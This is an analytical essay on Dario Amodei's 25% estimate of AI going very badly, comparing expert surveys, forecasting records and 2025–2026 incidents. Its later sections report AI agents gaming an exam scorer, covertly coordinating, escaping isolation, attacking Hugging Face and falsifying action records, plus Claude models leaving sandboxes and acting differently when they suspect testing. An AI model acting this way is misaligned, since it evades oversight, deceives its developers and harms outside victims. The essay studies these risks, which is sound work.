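If the year passes without one, the estimate should fall to about 14%. The inputs are still guesses, but critics can now dispute each of them and ask for an explanation if the estimate doesn't move. Some people do revise their estimates in public. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) explains a rise from 3.38% in a little over a year. The decimal places are meaningless, but readers can examine the reasons given for the fivefold increase. Amodei's range has hardly changed since 2023, and people can ask him why only because he gave one.

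This defense doesn't refute the objection that the 25% is ambiguous. An estimate helps people make decisions or expose disagreements only if they know what it is an estimate of. Hinton's admission that these figures are gut feelings is less of a problem, because people can act on a gut feeling without mistaking it for a measurement.

The missing base rate limits what a government can do with such a number. Narayanan and Kapoor think a democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject, and a bare 25% estimate is such a belief. They don't object to forecasts made privately or as research. They also warn that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny probability of it would outweigh everything else. That warning has little force against Amodei's estimate, because someone who believed the risk was 25%, or even 5%, would have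 reason to take it seriously out of ordinary caution.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice depends on a judgment about the same risk. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think such restrictions would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely. A reader asked how they could know that if the forecasts are so unreliable. They put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, which is a reasonable principle for lawmakers, though Harlan Stewart of MIRI would put that burden on the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's more useful suggestion is to look for policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, so that no one has to settle on 25%.

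The defense does not answer the complaint about borrowed authority. It gives Amodei good reasons to state a number, but it doesn't show that other people should adopt his number because he runs Anthropic.

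## What surveys and forecasting records show

If running Anthropic is no reason to trust Amodei's estimate, a better one might come from a survey, since averaging many people's guesses cancels out some of their individual mistakes, or from someone who has often been right about AI. Researchers have asked AI specialists, superforecasters and a lecture audience how likely AI is to go very badly, and the typical answers range from below 1% to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

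### A panel of 272 specialists

The most detailed recent study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from biased decisions and scams to new weapons. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. There were three rounds, one a month from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

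For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to count, such as a total surveillance state or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

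Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the five risks they considered most severe, plus misalignment.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
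| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| False information | 13% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

The experts thought pragmatic measures would cut most of these probabilities by about 40% to 60%. Even with those measures, they put five risks above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. They put none of the 24 risks below 5%.

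Amodei says that people's choices determine the size of the risk, and the panel broadly agrees. Its estimates give less support to his claim that the right choices could make the risk very small. If good policy cut his 25% by the same proportion as it cut the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, about 14% would remain. But the "pragmatic" measures the panel considered may be much weaker than the ones he now wants, which include a government power to block unsafe models. Saeri and colleagues also described the scenario only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies, and the survey did not ask which measures would work.

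### Why these figures can't be added up or compared with 25%

Eighteen risks of 10% each add up to 180%, which can't be a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they think the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. A plague designed with AI's help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies does harm mostly by making other disasters more likely. If nearly all the catastrophes the experts had in mind came from the same few events, the overall chance could be little higher than 21.5%, the largest single figure. The answers are compatible with almost any overall chance from there to near certainty.

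The 21.5% and Amodei's 25% measure different things. A wave of AI-assisted cybercrime that did as much financial damage as Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion in 2005, would qualify as catastrophic even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year. Someone could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 and a 1% chance that AI ever brings down civilization.

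But the panel looked only five years ahead, while Amodei set no time limit, so his figure includes disasters in the 2030s and later that theirs leaves out.

Estimates depend heavily on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that in forecasting tournaments where the threshold was about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their own panel's highest figure is at least 60 times as high as any of these. Some of the difference must come from who answered, but the tournaments' threshold was also 800 times as high as the panel's, which would lower anyone's estimate.

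The researchers also give a 95% interval for each average, which for dangerous capabilities runs from 17% to 26%. The interval indicates how much the average might have changed with a different group of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true risk probably lies in that range, because the whole group could be wrong in the same direction. An average of 17% may be close to hardly any individual expert's estimate, because the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power. In their comments on misalignment, some expected AI to be capable of long, sophisticated cyberattacks by 2030, while others thought AI had no goals of its own.

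### How the panel was chosen

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, whom they found through nominations from other experts and a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals. About a fifth of them (163) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves. Members needed two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers and risk managers at banks, but only nine members worked for a leading AI company.

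Surveying people who have spent two years working on AI risk is a good way to find experts who understand it, but it probably selects for worry, because someone who thinks the risk is nonsense is unlikely to do that work or volunteer for a long survey about it. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew well, so people who study cyberattacks rated cyberattacks, and only 34 people rated environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and point out that their experts have no record of accurate forecasts.

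Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organizers of a public event on AI's existential risks at Harvard asked the audience beforehand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment. The average answer was 50.5%. AI researchers had averaged 16.2% on a very similar question in 2023. The wording had changed slightly, and AI had advanced a great deal in between, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably not typical.

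### What AI researchers said in 2023

The researchers' figure comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). AI Impacts chose researchers who had published at leading conferences, whether or not they worked on risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the respondents' estimates of the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That is close to the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, so it matches Amodei's "really, really badly" much better than $100 billion in losses does.

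For the next 100 years, the mean estimate was 14.4% and the median was 5%. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, while the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. Five researchers who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 49% would produce these two figures. If the highest answer had been 99% instead, the mean would have risen to 24.4% and the median would still have been 5%.

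The median, 5%, better describes a typical researcher. The mean, 14%, is more useful to someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, because it gives weight to the minority who see a large danger. Reporting only the median hides that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance. Most researchers gave a number much lower than 14%, so the mean can also mislead when reported alone.

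At least three-quarters of the researchers gave a lower figure than Amodei's 25%. Their median answer was 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points. The bottom of that span can't be above the median, so the top can't be above 24.9%. The comparison is rough because Amodei was answering a vaguer question.

One reason not to take the researchers' numbers too literally is that they varied with the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that people's *inability to control* advanced AI would cause it, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second number shouldn't be higher than the first. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.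 If a few words can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

The estimates also barely moved between 2022 and 2023. On the question without a time limit, the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% and the median stayed at 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, changed researchers' views of how close human-level AI was. The researchers seem to have treated the speed of progress and the chance of disaster as largely separate questions.

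Field's survey found that many AI experts, though highly skilled at machine learning, know little about the main ideas in AI safety. This could mean the median of 5% is too low, because many respondents had never seriously considered how people might lose control of AI. But people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, so those who know more about AI safety may have been worried before they learned about it.

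AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2024, the fourth round since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. The median respondent in that round expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The result doesn't show how likely they think a very bad outcome is, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction has ample reason to want a slowdown, and so does one who worries mainly about jobs.

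### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to try to improve on one-off surveys. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, made forecasts and discussed them in several stages over four months. The organizers wanted participants to explain their reasons and try to persuade one another.

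The groups' final estimates still differed widely. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Amodei's 25% is about 65 times the superforecasters' figure, but his estimate also covers disasters that people survive.

Estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus are close to those of the tournament's specialists. The updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, Metaculus users' average estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about three percentage points from AI. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 attributed about ten percentage points of extinction risk this century to AI.

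| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | 50.5% (mean) |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No limit | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 14.4% (mean), 5% (median) |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
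| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The figures differ partly because they measure different outcomes, and the rows that count only extinction or near-extinction have the lowest figures. But specialists and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

Superforecasters have the better record on ordinary questions about politics and economics, which is a reason to listen to them. They are also used to seeing alarming predictions fail, and they don't work in a field that attracts people who fear AI. But they have shown their skill mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two and resemble past events, and an AI catastrophe would have no precedent.

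The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) released the tournament's first accuracy results in September 2025, covering short-range questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

Two months later the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, make new forecasts about once a month for three years. The institute repeats some questions so that it can record how people change their minds. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth round, from April and May 2026. The panelists predicted how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity, 9 to agriculture and 10 to the rise of humans. Among those who had answered the question nine months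 earlier, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The superforecasters had moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the groups had shrunk by half. The two groups almost agreed on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which LEAP defines as affordable AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If it comes, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

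These forecasts concern the size of AI's impact, and a technology as important as the rise of humans could be very good or fatal. On the same panel, about 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These answers are not evidence against a 25% chance of disaster, because someone who agreed with Amodei would also expect a good outcome and answer "positive".

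LEAP also has a weakness in how it settles some questions. Its AGI question, for example, depends on whether most panelists will one day agree that AGI exists. A panelist could expect AGI in 2035 but think their colleagues will take ten years to admit it. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its description of another question after readers noticed a similar problem. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in detail.

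### Who has predicted AI progress best

The writer Benjamin Todd made the fullest recent comparison of forecasting records in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scoring 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that anything they promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

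Some of the forecasts were far off. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year before the deadline and 94% by September. Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

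Other forecasters did better over shorter periods. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was about 73%. The only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Most of the errors were still underestimates, like those Todd found, but these forecasters did anticipate the trend.

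Nearly all of these questions concern test scores, revenue or the length of tasks that AI can finish. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Someone could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still have been badly wrong about AI's effects on the wider world.

### Amodei's own forecasts

Todd scored company leaders as a group, so Amodei's own record needs a separate look. He has made at least three forecasts with dates.

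At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. The 90% forecast did not come true across the software industry by September 2025. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard on a small blog, complains that the claim was quietly narrowed to Anthropic once the deadline passed. The criticism is fair because he had not limited the original forecast to his own company. But he was right about the direction, and his forecast was much closer for Anthropic than for everyone else. Under Todd's rule, he would have had until September 2026.

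In May 2025, Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, so the forecast period ends in May 2030. Intelligibberish rates the forecast as unlikely. It would be hard to prove wrong even in 2030, because he said only that AI *could* do this.

The forecast most relevant to Amodei's 25% estimate is about when powerful AI will arrive. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes part of the accompanying list of abilities, which closely matches Amodei's definition of powerful AI. In January 2026, Amodei was more cautious and saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one or two years.

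This forecast is nearly due. AI has arguably reached the level he described in mathematics, but his definition covers most fields, and expert reviewers were still rejecting AI-written research papers in the fall. Developments usually take up to three times as long as company leaders forecast. If that holds for the 22 months from March 2025 to January 2027, powerful AI would arrive between January 2027 and September 2030. His forecast would then have been too early, but closer than that of the median LEAP panelist, who expects AGI around 2050 under a similar but not identical definition.

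Amodei seems better at predicting what AI will be able to do than how quickly the rest of the economy will respond. He has a commercial interest in predicting fast progress, since it attracts investors and customers. Intelligibberish dismisses such predictions as marketing, but they can be marketing and still be accurate. Todd's results suggest that discounting them entirely would have been a mistake.

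### Why a good record on progress isn't enough

Accuracy about AI progress doesn't necessarily carry over to predictions of disaster. Todd calls Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that accuracy carried over, people should trust Kokotajlo's 70% to 80% estimate of disaster more than Amodei's 25%. But LeCun was too skeptical about the speed of progress in 2026, and that doesn't prove him wrong about whether machines will want to dominate anyone.

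Predicting AI progress takes different knowledge from predicting whether AI will cause a disaster. The overall chance of disaster is the chance that powerful AI arrives times the chance of disaster if it does, and a forecaster's record on progress is evidence only of how well they judge the first factor. Forecasters can predict progress fairly well by extending trends in computing power and test scores and correcting the forecast every few months. There is no trend to extend for the second factor, which depends on whether training gives AI the aims its developers intended, whether defenses hold, and what governments do in an emergency.

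Superforecasters have mostly been wrong about the first factor, the chance that powerful AI arrives, but that can't explain why their estimates of disaster are so low. Suppose the tournament's superforecasters thought in 2022 that there was only a 20% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Had they been certain it was coming, and changed nothing else, their 0.38% estimate of extinction would have risen to 1.9%. If they had already given powerful AI an 80% chance, as LEAP's superforecasters now give AGI, certainty would have raised their estimate to only about 0.5%. Either way, most of their disagreement with Amodei is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

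Those calculations assume that the chance of disaster doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives, which is probably too generous to the superforecasters. AI that arrives in 2028 leaves much less time for safety research and new laws than AI that arrives in 2060. Anyone surprised by the speed of progress should therefore raise the second factor too. It's unclear by how much, because MIRI, Amodei, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about whether more time would solve the problem.

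Amodei's record gives his opinion extra weight on whether powerful AI is coming soon, but little on whether it will go badly. The panels have no better claim to be right about the second question. The MIT and Queensland experts know the dangers well but have no forecasting record, and the superforecasters earned their record on other kinds of questions. Someone who trusted all these groups a little would probably put the chance of extinction or something equally permanent below 25%, but well above 0.38%.

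A more relevant record would contain forecasts about safety, such as how often models will deceive their developers or whether a particular defense will work. Amodei made one in January, about how closely Claude would follow its constitution by the end of 2026. A few dozen such forecasts, with dates and clear tests, would be better evidence of the quality of his 25% estimate than any number of correct predictions about coding.

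## What events and tests of 2025 and 2026 show about each danger

Some of the dangers Amodei describes appeared in 2026 as incidents, test results and economic figures. These are evidence about how dangerous AI is, which a good forecasting record can't provide. How people interpret this evidence depends partly on how likely they already thought a bad outcome was. A hopeful reader might start with a 5% chance that AI goes really, really badly, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A worried reader might start at 50%, Geoffrey Irving's estimate if someone creates superintelligence.

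### Agents that attacked another company

The best-documented case of AI acting against its developer's wishes is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after bypassing the barriers between them and the internet.

The trouble began during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal system. They also found a way to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the shared system in early July did not realize what the notes meant. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed.

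On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a very hard cybersecurity exam. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a new message board.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research, to investigate what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments.

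Within hours the agents could produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the exam's automatic scorer would also check how they had found each answer, so they tried to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found. The agents also studied how to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

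The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They then gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. OpenAI was slow to realize that its own agents were responsible, as this timeline shows (OpenAI; Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

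| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for others |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board during the exam |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
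| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents carried out the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

An optimist can point out that the agents were working to pass an exam, not to rule anyone. They often got in each other's way, the damage was small, and OpenAI could still stop them once it noticed. The company has since tightened its monitoring and isolated its test systems better. If AI is going to turn out fine, an optimist would expect to see early accidents that lead to better engineering.

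A worried reader would point to what the agents wrote while they worked. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." Some gave up on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting passwords that might be useful to the group. This is the closest real example so far of the power-seeking that MIRI predicts, and it makes MIRI's argument look less theoretical.

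Suppose both readers accept the invented probabilities used earlier, a 60% chance of a serious escape if AI is heading for disaster and a 20% chance if it isn't. The hopeful reader should then go from 5% to about 14%, and the worried one from 50% to 75%. But the hopeful reader may think such an escape was equally likely either way, and should then stay at 5%. Most of the disagreement is about those two probabilities, which readers can't learn from the incident itself.

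The agents' actions are also more certain than their motives. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential material, though METR says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI's own account puts more emphasis than METR's on agents looking online for ready-made solutions.

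### What tests of Claude found

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

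The rate of four in 481 million is probably low partly because most of those transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute got a much higher rate in a test where it had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), and those actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

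These disclosures made Anthropic less confident. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", and it gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November. The blogger Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the company's safety documents.

A "low" rating is compatible with Amodei's 25% because the rating covers one kind of danger from one current model, while his estimate covers every danger and every future model.

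The most encouraging result for Mythos 5.2 comes from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's 3.3%. If the result carries over to real use, it is good evidence for Amodei's view that careful developers can shrink the risk, because the rate fell by more than 90% while the models became more capable.

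Even a 3.1% chance is high for agents that can talk to each other. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery quickly spread to all the others. If 100 agents each had an independent 3.1% chance of finding and using a way out, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%.

A bigger problem is that Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's researchers also look for such suspicion inside the model, and in one audit they found signs that it had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

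To see why this matters, suppose a model never leaves its sandbox when it suspects a test. Let *s* be the share of runs in which it is suspicious. If it leaves in 3.1% of all runs, its rate when it isn't suspicious is

3.1% / (1 − *s*).

That rate is about 5% if *s* is 43% and about 78% if *s* is 96%. Neither figure is an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because these values of *s* come from other tests and the assumption of perfect behavior under suspicion is extreme. But the figures show that the same reassuring score can be consistent with very different behavior in the real world.

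Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's agents cheated because they knew they were taking an exam. Claude may have attacked real companies partly because it thought they were simulated. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way this suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or by how much.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other defenses would prevent a catastrophe, which means the reassurance depends largely on the tests being right.

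In January, Amodei forecast that by the end of the year Claude would almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. The sandbox result suggests he was nearly right, but the British test of Mythos 5 suggests that Claude was still far from that in the summer. Under the constitution, Claude is also supposed to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic's 43% figure suggests that it often doesn't, even if many of the choices involved are harmless.

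The hopeful reader would probably take the fall from 39% to 3.1% almost at face value. The worried reader would hardly change their view, because they would expect a dangerous model to pass such tests too. Better tests could reduce the disagreement, especially ones that show how the same model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

### How close AI is to causing a loss of control

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts worked on, concluded that AI systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control. AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that systems were improving in the relevant abilities and increasingly recognized when they were being tested. The report came out on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). That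 was five months before the attack on Hugging Face and nine months before Mythos 5.2, so its conclusion can't be applied to the systems that existed in December.

Its conclusion may still hold. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that, on tasks with checkable results, it did much better than Fable 5.1, the more restricted version of Anthropic's previous top model. METR was uncertain but thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development. Full automation would bring recursive self-improvement, which could shorten the time people have to react more than any other development.

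Partial automation also matters. Mowshowitz describes a separate investigation in which METR estimated that AI was making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. At 1.9 times, a year's work takes a little over six months. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this danger.

A hopeful reader sees AI as a tool that helps researchers but still can't replace them. A more worried reader cares less about these current limits than about how much AI speeds up research, because an assessment that AI can't take over yet could be out of date before anyone repeats it. The same speedup could also help safety researchers, if AI is as useful and honest in their work as it is elsewhere.

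### Hacking and biological weapons

The evidence about misuse mostly concerns what models can do. Computer Weekly reports that the International AI Safety Report found malicious use hard to assess because nobody collects systematic data on how common or severe it is. Tests can show that a model would help an attacker, but not how many attackers there are or how often they succeed.

AI models have clearly become better at hacking. Anthropic gave its models 1,829 known software flaws to find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards found 81.3%. The flaws were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data, but Mythos also does well on new ones. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that Mythos found flaws in Firefox at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor.

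Grinstead also said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The hopeful reader would expect this, as long as defenders get the best models first and use them. Anyone can use Anthropic's Fable, which blocks high-risk requests. Organizations have to apply for access to Mythos, although Claude Enterprise customers can also use it through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws.

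Firefox is a favorable case because Mozilla employs experts who fix flaws quickly, while a small hospital may run software that nobody has updated for years. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon be as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and anyone who can download a model can remove its safeguards. The worried reader would therefore see the defenders' lead as temporary. At worst, a wave of hacking would usually be a catastrophe that people could recover from, but if AI agents carried it out, they could also gain the computers they need to keep running outside anyone's control.

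The findings on biological weapons are more mixed. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to the results Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the teams used all 16 hours, Mythos 5.2 made them about seven times as fast. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without it.

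However, none of the reports scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The model often overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but he doubts this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a model that does reach it.

Practical obstacles may also stop people who have good instructions. Inside Privacy reports that the International AI Safety Report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the real-world risk, because making such a weapon is hard in practice. The low feasibility scores could mean that these obstacles are still effective. But there is also reason to worry, because only one attacker has to succeed and the estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to another.

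Waiting to see whether an attack happens would settle this slowly. Suppose the hopeful reader puts the chance of a devastating biological attack at 0.2% a year and the worried reader puts it at 3%. Ten years without an attack would be 98% likely on the hopeful view and 74% likely on the worried one, so it would be only weak evidence for the hopeful view, with a likelihood ratio of about four to three.

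### Governments with powerful AI

Amodei fears that governments will misuse AI, and in February 2026 his company, Anthropic, got into a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

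In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to the US supply chain, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) points out. The decision endangered a $200 million contract, and Anthropic could lose far more because the Pentagon also wanted to stop its other suppliers from doing business with the company.

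Anthropic sued, and Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the measures temporarily in March and permanently in August. She wrote in a ruling that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

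The ruling did not end the dispute. A separate designation under another law was before an appeals court in Washington, which had declined in April to suspend it. After Lin's decision, Pentagon official Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other technology. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

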